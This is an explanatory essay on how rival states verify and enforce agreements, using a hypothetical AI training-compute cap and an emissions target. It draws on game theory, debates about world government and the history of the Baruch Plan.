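# Verifying and Enforcing Agreements Between Rival Powers on AI and Climate

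## What does it mean to verify and enforce an agreement between rivals?

An agreement between rival states is a set of promises between governments that distrust one another and have no higher authority to hold them to their word. The United States and the Soviet Union made such agreements about nuclear weapons while each aimed missiles at the other. Governments have also made promises about greenhouse gas emissions, and researchers now study how promises about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might work. In any such agreement, each party must work out how to tell whether the other side is keeping its promises, which is usually called verification, and what it can do if the other side is not, which is usually called enforcement.

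Suppose the United States and China each made two promises. The first is not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 27 zeros). The second is to emit 20% less greenhouse gas in 2035 than in 2025. How would either government know if the other had cheated?

Developers train an AI model by running software that processes an enormous body of examples and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both use AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Specialists call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in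 FLOP, single arithmetic operations. If one chip sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, 100,000 chips need about four months to reach the limit in the AI promise.

To catch a breach of a limit on training compute, a rival has to find a very large computing job. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show whether its chips are training a model or running a chatbot for paying customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine nearly this case, in which two powers check compliance in each other's data centres. One difficulty they raise is distributed training, in which a developer spreads a single run over many smaller sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Another is that a fixed limit restrains less over time, because better algorithms yield a more capable model from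 the same number of operations. A rival that does detect a breach can protest, cut off trade in chips, or drop its own promise and start a larger run. By then the model's weights may have been copied, and no inspector can be sure of having found every copy.

The emissions promise looks easier to verify because emissions are less secret. Carbon dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, with smaller amounts from cement kilns and cleared forests. Methane comes from cattle, rice fields, landfills and leaking gas wells. Some large chimneys have meters, but cows and exhaust pipes don't, so a government calculates its total, called the national inventory, by multiplying the amount of each activity by an emission factor. Burning a tonne of hard coal, for example, emits roughly two and a half tonnes of carbon dioxide. A government could cheat by under-reporting its coal use or choosing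 an emission factor that is too low. A rival could check the inventory against trade figures, energy statistics and measurements of the air, but only after a delay, since an inventory usually appears more than a year after the end of the year it covers. If the rival found cheating, it could impose a border carbon charge on the other country's goods, based on the emissions from making them. It could also abandon its own emissions cuts, though this would make its own climate a little worse.

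### Monitoring, verification, compliance, enforcement

Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does, by satellite, instrument, inspector or spy. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, counts gathering the information as part of verification. So does *Verification in all its aspects, including the role of the United Nations* (2008), which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published and sixteen government experts wrote, including an American, a Russian and a Chinese official. The distinction is still useful because a state can collect clear photographs and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

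Compliance means acting as the agreement requires, and it comes in degrees. UNIDIR separates "technical" lapses from substantial ones and accidental breaches from deliberate ones, and some disputes arise because two parties interpret the same clause differently in good faith. A treaty between two states usually has no judge to settle such disputes. The United States and Russia set up joint bodies for their nuclear treaties, but UNIDIR describes these as private meetings where each side hears the other's complaints. If the two sides cannot agree, the injured party has to act alone, and its options include leaving the treaty.

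Enforcement is whatever makes a state lose more than it gains by breaking an agreement. It may be a sanction, a military threat, or the other side's withdrawal from the agreement. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it. He doubted that merely restoring the situation would deter anyone, since a state that loses only what it gained by cheating has little reason not to try. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recalls that Iklé summarized the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

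Verification can't provide certainty. *Verification, Compliance, and Compliance Enforcement* (DeSutter 2004), a speech by the American official then in charge of verification, gave the US test for an "effectively verifiable" treaty as reasonable confidence of detecting a breach in time to respond. Timing therefore links verification to enforcement. A method that reveals a breach after six months is good enough if the cheater needs ten years to profit, but nearly useless if the cheater needs only three months.

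Any part of this system can fail while the rest works. Under the AI promise, for example, inspectors might visit every data centre on the other side's list, judge honestly what they see and have severe sanctions behind them, but monitoring would still fail if a training run went on at a site missing from the list. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

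Satellites could find a hidden site and measure its heat, but governments could still fail to reach a judgement because they disagree about whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. The Reagan administration faced a similar problem with its "Yellow Rain" charges that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many friendly governments did not believe the evidence. Roberts makes the fair point that allies often find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

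Enforcement can also fail when everyone agrees that a training run broke the limit but nobody responds. According to UNIDIR, the United States used satellite images in 1993 to support its case in the UN Security Council that North Korea was violating its nuclear obligations, but the Council did not act on the breach. Diplomacy continued outside the Council, and according to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in shifting North Korea's position. Enforcement therefore had some effect even though the Council did not act.

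Compliance can also fail while verification and enforcement work, as when a state cheats and its rival promptly catches and punishes it. A more difficult case is a state that complies perfectly but cannot prove it, because its rival may then cheat out of fear.

### Three payoff tables

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what each side could gain by breaking it. Game theorists show these gains in payoff tables. In the tables below, state A chooses a row and state B chooses a column. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

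Two neighbouring countries with a shared road have to settle on which side to drive:

| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a pure coordination problem. If B drives on the right, A only hurts itself by driving on the left. Nobody gains by cheating, so once the parties have made the agreement, it needs no inspection or enforcement. Technical standards, such as the layout of a machine-readable passport, come close to this.

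A limit on weapons may look more like this:

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by keeping the limit and 2 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 2 each, though both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to cheat alone (4 in the table), R the reward for mutual restraint (3), P the punishment for mutual cheating (2) and S the sucker's payoff for restraint while the other side cheats (1).

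Swap the two highest numbers and the problem changes:

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can catch a hare alone. A now prefers to keep the limit if B keeps it (4 against 3) and to cheat if B cheats (2 against 1), so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps the limit, and treat the numbers as amounts rather than rankings. Keeping the limit is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and cheating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Keeping the limit is better only when *p* is above one half. If keeping it alone would be ruinous for A, say −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be above seven eighths. A state in that position can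 sincerely want the agreement and still break it because it sees a one-in-five chance that the other side will cheat.

Good verification may be enough in a stag hunt because it raises *p*, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is honest. There, something also has to lower the payoff of 4 from cheating, either a penalty or the prospect that the rival will stop cooperating in later rounds.

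"Coordination treaty" here means an agreement by which states limit their own conduct on a stated subject while each keeps its government, its armed forces and the ability to leave. The term covers all three tables, so it is much broader than game theorists' "coordination problem," which refers only to the driving case.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 political science article, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international problems they are supposed to illustrate. It called for better models of how states enforce agreements with no government over them. The objection has force because each game allows one choice between two moves, whereas real governments can cheat a little, watch, retaliate and walk out. They can also decline to join, an option included in a version of the prisoner's dilemma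 described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In that version, staying out is worse than mutual restraint but better than mutual cheating, so a rational player takes part only if she expects the other to cooperate. This fits UNIDIR's observation that credible verification can persuade states to sign in the first place. The simple games are still useful for identifying what tempts states to cheat, which differs between emissions and AI.

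### Free riding and breakout

A tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same warming wherever it is emitted, and nearly two hundred countries emit it. Each country therefore pays the full cost of its own cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit. This gives it an incentive to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the cost.

Economists study free riding with the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player either keeps an endowment or contributes it to a common pot, which grows by some factor and is divided equally among all players. If ten countries start with 10 units each and the pot triples, each ends with 30 when all contribute. If one holds back, it ends with 37 and the others with 27. A country gets back only 3 of the 10 units it contributes, and with a hundred countries it would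 get back only 0.3, so the model implies that free riding is more tempting in larger groups. Brennan and Brooks, whose reply the encyclopedia reports, disagree. They argue that further contributions are worth less as the public good accumulates, so the temptation grows with the number of countries already contributing rather than with the size of the group.

Free riding on emissions at least does its harm slowly. If a country with a tenth of the world's emissions exceeds its limit by 20% for a year, the world total for that year rises by 2%, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises by far less. Other countries have time to notice, argue and respond before the breach does them much harm.

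A few developers in a few countries lead in AI, and their governments want it partly for an advantage over one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI systems or making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, can move even rivals to cooperate, but that a state that holds back alone may fall behind strategically. One temptation is therefore breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a decisive capability before others can respond.

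Breakout is an old worry in arms control. Roberts points to the chemical and biological fields, where civilian industry gives states a latent capacity to make weapons. AI chips also serve both civilian and military ends, and they can be switched between permitted and forbidden work. A country lawfully using 100,000 chips for inference could switch them to a forbidden training run and, on the arithmetic above, finish in about four months if the connections between the chips were fast enough. No one knows whether one such run would yield anything decisive, but a government that fears it might has a reason to cheat first. Baker argues that weak verification generally deters cheating less, tempts states to cheat pre-emptively, and leaves less chance of stopping a state that cheats.

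The contrast has limits. Climate policy is partly competitive, because emissions cuts can raise costs for a steelmaker that sells abroad. In AI, a country can also free ride on the caution of others, relying on them to prevent an accident that would harm everyone.

Baker expects that without effective verification, states will face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with low trust. A government that believes uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, including the winner of the race, has the payoffs of an assurance game and mainly needs reassurance about its rival. A government that expects the winner to dominate has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about the rival's restraint only makes cheating look safer. Such a government may also want no agreement at all. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States could govern the most advanced AI by domestic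 law, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through strict export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights.

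## Do rivals need a common government to bind each other?

Inside a country, a court can order a firm that breaks a contract to pay, and officials can seize the firm's money if it refuses. Rival states have no such court above them, and the most direct remedy would be to create one. This would be political unification, which goes much further than a coordination treaty because it places several states under one authority that can make, judge and enforce rules against a member's will.

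Many institutions fall between the two, and five questions help to place them: whether the other members can bind a dissenter to a new rule, who judges a breach, who controls the means of force, whether a member may leave, and how broad the institution's remit is.

| | Can others bind a dissenter to new rules? | Who judges a breach? | Who holds the force? | May a member leave? | How wide is the subject? |
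|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bilateral arms treaty** | No, both must agree | Each party for itself, often after talks in a joint commission | Each party | Yes, usually on three to six months' notice | One or a few classes of weapons |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Sometimes: a large majority can speed up cuts in chemicals already covered | The meeting of the parties, with advice from a committee | Each state | Yes, on a year's notice | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and some substitutes |
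| **World Trade Organization (WTO)** | Rarely, since members decide nearly everything by consensus | Panels of trade experts; the appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 | Each state; the WTO can only authorise trade retaliation | Yes, on six months' notice | Trade in goods and services, and intellectual property |
| **European Union (EU)** | Yes in many fields, but not on defence or most taxes | The EU's Court of Justice, which can fine members | Each state | Yes, normally within two years | Wide, but only where the members have given it powers by treaty |
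| **Federal state** | Yes | Federal courts | Mainly the federal government | Usually no | Most of public life, shared with the member states |

There is no sharp line between treaties and governments, and states can give up some kinds of control while keeping others. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that votes against faster cuts in a listed chemical still has to make them, though the protocol is not a government. WTO members have given up more control over judging disputes than over making rules. The EU can overrule and fine its members. But *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, points out that members still make their own decisions on defence, so the EU could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war.

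Control of armed force and the right to leave probably matter most, because a state with its own army and a legal right to leave can ultimately refuse every other obligation. Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016 and left in 2020, after a long dispute over the terms. Eleven southern states tried to leave the United States in 1860 and 1861, and the federal army forced them back in.

### The case for a common power

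In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the rulers of Europe form a perpetual and irrevocable alliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, he took the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people who want to survive have reason to accept a common ruler and applied it to the rulers themselves. A permanent congress would settle their quarrels. If a member defied the congress or broke the treaty, the others would declare it a public enemy and attack it together at common expense. This threat could deter cheating, but the members would have to supply the soldiers, and each would be tempted to leave the fighting to the rest.

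Albert Einstein responded to the atomic bomb by calling for a world government. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* quotes him as saying in January 1946 that preventing war was virtually impossible while sovereign states kept separate armaments. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to the same year, he wanted this government to have a constitution, the power to settle conflicts by judicial decision, and "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". A longer extract in Global Governance Forum's *Albert Einstein* adds that he would call a nation peace-loving only if it was ready to hand over its military force.

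Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, described how a common government would work. Member states would keep only local police. Their other forces would merge, and soldiers would serve away from their home regions, as they had in Austria-Hungary, so that local loyalties influenced them less. The people of each country would elect its representatives by secret ballot. No member could secede, and Einstein admitted that this carried a risk of civil war. He wanted to confine the government to security but wasn't sure this was possible, since economic upheavals can also lead to war.

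Einstein wanted the Soviet Union to join but would have gone ahead without it. The new body would keep no military secrets, admit Soviet observers to every session and impose no penalty for staying out. He still saw "great peril" in this course, with good reason, because a pooled army of most countries except the Soviet Union would have looked to Moscow much like an alliance against it, despite any assurances in the body's constitution.

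His argument is strongest against agreements that limit one weapon but leave national armies in place, because a government that goes to war can then rebuild whatever it gave up.

### Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant on the alternatives

Hobbes did not think that states needed a ruler above them. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that individuals without a government live in misery, whereas states protect their subjects' livelihoods even when the states are at odds with one another. He considered leagues between commonwealths lawful and "profitable for the time they last", a modest claim that fits an arms treaty quite well. But his argument that states can do without a common ruler depends on their ability to protect their people, and nuclear missiles can destroy a population without first defeating its army. Uncontrolled AI would weaken his argument in the same way if it could cause comparable harm.

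Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted that Saint-Pierre's federation would work, and thought that if it existed for a single day it would last forever. But he thought rulers would not create it voluntarily, so it would take a revolution, which might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages". An argument by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrates the danger. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he once argued that the atomic bomb had made a global government necessary at once, and that war against the Soviet Union was the only way to get it.

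Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) called for a federation of free states that would protect each member's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state. He thought that laws weaken as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would be "a soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The subjects of a world tyranny would also be unable to flee abroad or hope for foreign help. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* discusses *Bounding Power*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Deudney replies that a world government would have no foreign enemies, which are the usual excuse for conscription, heavy taxes and repression. His reply is incomplete, because rulers also use rebellion as an excuse, and a world government that forbade secession would probably face rebels.

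Scholars disagree about whether Kant permanently rejected a world state. In the passage at the centre of the dispute, he writes that reason requires states to accept common laws and form a growing state of states. He adds that because states do not want this, a league must serve as a "negative surrogate". Jürgen Habermas and others find this inconsistent and argue that Kant's own principles require a world federation that can coerce its members.

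Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, thinks Kant was consistent in wanting a voluntary league to begin with and a federation with coercive powers as the ideal that states should eventually choose to join. Individuals with no government gain from even a bad state because it brings law where there was none, but states already have law inside their borders. A powerful state that forced others into a union could destroy freedoms their citizens had won, and even a well-meaning one would override those citizens' right to govern themselves.

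*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* argues that Kant never required a world state. On this account, his league has a legislature to define the rights of states and a court to settle disputes about them, but no executive to enforce their decisions. Public law ends the lawless condition between states even though states may still break it. Kleingeld's account fits the disputed passage better, since Kant says there that reason demands a state of states. The paper's account gives more weight to his remark, near the end of the essay, that a federation for avoiding war is the only lawful condition compatible with the freedom of states. The difference has little practical effect for rival powers, because on both accounts nobody may force an unwilling state into a world state.

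*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* summarises "Why a World State Is Inevitable", a paper by the American international relations theorist Alexander Wendt. He argues that societies want others to recognise them as independent, but modern weapons and global economic forces leave the weaker ones at the mercy of great powers. He expects them to come to see that only a world state can protect them, and each new war to push them further towards it. This state could leave local politics and culture alone as long as it could prevent its members from making war. Wendt thinks looser international institutions would not be enough because they can't stop a great power that decides to use violence.

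Deudney shares the worry about great powers but is less confident about the outcome. He thinks states may keep tolerating anarchy even though it will eventually lead to a nuclear war, which might leave nobody able to build a world state. His view seems better, since the strongest states would have to give up the most and need protection least. In any case, a forecast without a date is of little use to governments that have to decide about weapons or AI in the next ten years.

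### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. The idea came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal and from its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the group's report of March 1946 assumed inspection alone would not be enough. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines, refineries and reactors from which bomb material comes. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the system collapsed. Nations could still do peaceful research and run power stations.

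Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for international "managerial control or ownership" of every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and for licensing and inspection of the rest. He also wanted only the Authority to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise misuse. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry, though he still wanted the Authority to have "dominion" over the world's uranium and thorium.

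Ownership by the Authority would have made inspection simpler. An inspector in a national plant has to work out what the operators are doing with the material. If only the Authority may lawfully run such a plant, any plant run by anyone else is a breach, whatever its operators intend.

Baruch listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance: having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers can veto a punishment in the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator, because of the danger of breakout. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

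Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls and punishments were working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, secrecy about its uranium and about its scientific progress, and that his government was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

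By the five tests, the plan was close to unification on one narrow subject. An international body would have run part of each member's industry, and no great power could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch did not mention a right to leave. But he gave the Authority no army, so any serious punishment would have depended on governments willing to fight.

Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could already go to war over it, and changing the voting rules would not make them more willing to. The Commission practically conceded the point in the version it later adopted. According to a contemporary report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, that version provided that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which states can use without waiting for the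 Council. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic" within days of Baruch's speech.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country's own law would set the penalties, and two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), quoted him as saying the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". In July, according to the news report *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that no inspection could guarantee peace. By March 1947, as *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reported, he was arguing that unlimited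 international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

Gromyko had reason to object, because a foreign-run body would have owned plants on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union had few friends in the Commission that designed it. But Moscow did change its position on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, the scientist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, where he kept his veto.

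Stalin probably did not mean to accept any such controls. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption, and OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

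Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected to keep it for years. Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Since nobody set up the Authority, we can learn little from the plan's failure about whether such a body could work. The failure does support Rousseau's doubt that rivals can agree to create one.

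### Arms limits without an authority

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, and later their warheads, by treaty. No international body owned the technology or punished violators. Each side monitored the other's compliance, and either could withdraw. Rivals can therefore limit dangerous weapons without a common government.

Einstein could have accepted this and kept most of his argument. The treaties left both countries with thousands of nuclear weapons and the ability to use them, and deterrence or luck may have done more than any treaty to prevent a war between them.

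The treaties also dealt with an easier problem than Baruch's. A dozen hidden warheads make little difference when each side has thousands, but under a total ban they might make a country the only nuclear power in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and that they see no obvious point at which the value of AI levels off in the same way. If they are right, a strict limit on AI has more in common with Baruch's problem than with the treaties of the 1970s. A looser limit that left both sides with powerful systems and made a small breach survivable would be closer to the treaties.

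### Would a treaty that stopped dangerous AI be a world government?

The suspicion that strong international control amounts to world government goes back at least to the Baruch Plan, when Time magazine attributed the Soviet rejection to fear of "any semblance of world government". The suspicion is better supported for AI because private companies do most of the work, the technology is already in use across the economy, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge the field easier to enter than nuclear technology was. An authority that could stop dangerous AI everywhere would have to know where the chips are and what they are computing. It might also have to know what researchers are working on, since a draft agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would restrict some research as well as large training runs. It is hard to see how an authority could exercise such powers in every country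 without acting as a government.

Under the two-country promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, neither government could change the limit without the other's agreement. Each would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, keep its own armed forces and be free to leave. The treaty would cover only computing jobs above a stated size. Foreign inspectors might be stationed in every large data centre, but they would have no authority to give orders. The treaty would be very intrusive, but it would not give either country the power to govern the other.

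However, such a treaty would come under pressure to grow, because the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved and a single reluctant member could block a reduction. The members could follow the Montreal Protocol and let a large majority tighten the limit for everyone. This would bring the agreement closer to a government on only one of the five tests.

Countries that never join pose a bigger difficulty. If the members cut off such a country's supply of chips, or threaten to bomb its data centres, they are imposing a rule on people who never agreed to it, and a right to leave does not help a state that is already outside. The charge that the members are acting as a world government is strongest in this case, and Kant's argument against forcing unwilling states into a union applies to much of what they might do. The members could reply that they are defending themselves, which is fair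 if the danger is real and near, but they would be judging that for themselves.

Defenders of a treaty can point to its narrow scope and to the right to leave. A government can tax, conscript and imprison people over almost anything, but a treaty body can act only on its stated subject. A limit set as a number of computing operations is also harder to stretch than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". Einstein, though, doubted that a world government could be kept to security, which is a warning that subjects tend to widen. If the body abuses its powers, a member can leave, whereas people under a universal monarchy could not.

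But the right to leave may defeat the treaty's purpose. Arms treaties usually require three to six months' notice, and 100,000 suitable chips could finish the forbidden training run in about four months. A country could use those chips for lawful work until the day it gave notice. Einstein ruled out secession and accepted the risk of civil war. Nuclear powers can't sensibly do the same in a treaty, because a war to keep a member in could be worse than the breach.

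Negotiators could make leaving slower without forbidding it. They could require a longer notice period, keep inspectors in place until it ends, and limit how many chips any one country holds. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason, so that none would gain too much if the agreement collapsed. A government determined to break out could still expel the inspectors on the first day. The right to leave is therefore safe only if the remaining members can catch up with the country that leaves, or make it regret leaving, before it gains a decisive lead.

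## Why would a state keep a promise that no court can enforce?

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states cheat because they play only once. Rival powers deal with each other year after year, so a state that cheats will face the other side's response later. If it expects to lose more from that response than it would gain by cheating, it will keep its promise without a court. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

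### A worked example

Suppose two states agree to limit a weapon. Each gets a payoff of 3 a year while both keep the limit and 1 a year if both race to build more. A state that cheats while the other keeps the limit gets 5 that year. Both states value a payoff a tenth less for each year it is delayed. Both keep the limit until one catches the other cheating, then race forever, a severe rule that game theorists call the grim trigger.

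In the notation used earlier, T is now 5, R is 3 and P is 1. The discount factor, *d*, is 0.9. Permanent restraint is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*), or 30. Permanent racing is worth P/(1 − *d*), or 10.

Now let *p* be the chance that the other side catches a breach in the year it happens. A state that cheats for one year gets 5 at once. If the other side catches it, the race starts next year, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today. Otherwise the state can go back to keeping the limit, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Cheating is therefore worth 5 + 9*p* + 27(1 − *p*), or 32 − 18*p*, against 30 for honesty. It pays only if *p* is below one ninth, about 11%. In general, the agreement holds if

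*p* ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − R) / (*d*(R − P)).

The formula compares the gain from one year of cheating, T − R, with the yearly loss from racing, R − P, summed over all future years. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year until the other side notices.

Inspectors can therefore miss eight breaches in nine and still deter cheating, a far lower detection rate than governments usually demand. But this result depends on states valuing future payoffs highly and on cheating bringing only a modest gain. If next year's payoff counted for only half as much as this year's, detection would have to be certain. With *d* back at 0.9 and a cheating payoff of 20 instead of 5, the detection chance has to be about 94%. At 21, even a state that is sure to be caught gets 21 + 9 = 30, the same as it would get by complying, so above 21 no inspection system can sustain the agreement.

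The speed of detection and response matters as well as the chance of detection. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) uses a similar model built around the delay before a state can detect a breach and respond. With the payoffs above, the model implies that if detection is certain but slow, the agreement can hold despite a delay of six years when cheating yields 5 a year, but only one year when it yields 20.

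He also found that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose. If restraint were worth 4 to one state and 2 to the other, deterring the second from cheating would require a 33% chance of detection instead of 11%. The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s may be an example. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan, and Japan cheated. But a much weaker state may accept bad terms and keep to them, since a race would hurt it more.

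### Prizes that end the contest

The grim trigger works only if the injured side can still retaliate after a breach. Fearon gives the example of a civil war that ends in a power-sharing deal. The faction that gains control of the state may be able to eliminate its opponents in a single breach, so the opponents' threat to retaliate does little to deter it.

In the example above, suppose that a secret breach gives one state a permanent lead worth 4 a year and leaves its rival unable to respond. Breaching is then worth 40, compared with 30 for keeping the promise, and discovering the breach afterwards changes nothing. Inspectors would have to detect preparations for the breach while the rival could still stop them or catch up. Whether a lead in AI would work this way is disputed.

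Negotiators can also reduce the payoff from cheating, for instance by limiting the stocks or equipment a cheater would start from. Lowering that payoff from 20 to 10 cuts the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 94% to 39%, and may be easier than designing inspections that almost never fail.

### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Racing forever also punishes the state that was cheated. In the example, the injured state gets 1 a year instead of 3, a loss worth 18 at the time of the breach. After a breach, both states would therefore do better to forgive it and return to the agreement. If a state expects that to happen, the threat of a permanent race won't deter it from cheating.

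A threat of shorter punishment is easier to believe. When detection is certain and cheating yields 5, two years of racing followed by a return to the limit are enough to deter it. When cheating yields 20, it takes 28 years. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found the same pattern in a model of tariffs (*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996). With tariffs starting at 100%, two periods of punishment were enough to support a 5% cut, but even endless punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37%.

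Short punishments also do less damage after a mistake. If honest behaviour sets off a false alarm one year in twenty, a grim trigger will end an agreement after twenty years on average, even if nobody cheats.

Another solution is a penalty that benefits the punisher. Suppose the cheater has to keep the limit for a year while the injured side exceeds it. The injured side gets 5 that year, so it has no reason to forgive. If the cheater gets 0 that year and then 3 a year again, accepting the penalty is worth 27, compared with 10 for a permanent race. The penalty also deters cheating, since cheating and then accepting it is worth slightly less than staying honest (29.3 against 30). But a great power may not agree to fall behind its rival for a year, especially if it fears that the rival will use the year to attack.

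### A long future makes bargaining harder

The worked example has only one possible deal, but real negotiators can write an agreement in many ways, and each side prefers different terms. Suppose one version gives A a payoff of 4 a year and B a payoff of 2, and another version reverses these payoffs. Getting the better version is worth an extra 2 a year, which comes to 20 in total with a discount factor of 0.9 and 40 with a factor of 0.95. States that care more about the future therefore gain more by holding out for better terms, and they mind waiting less.

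Fearon concludes that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but may make it harder to reach. In his model, two states go without a deal until one gives way. If each state knows only its own cost of waiting, the average delay is about 11 years when they discount the future by 10% a year and about 22 years when they discount it by 5%. The delay also depends on the stakes. In a case where the better terms are worth about 20% more than the worse ones, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium.

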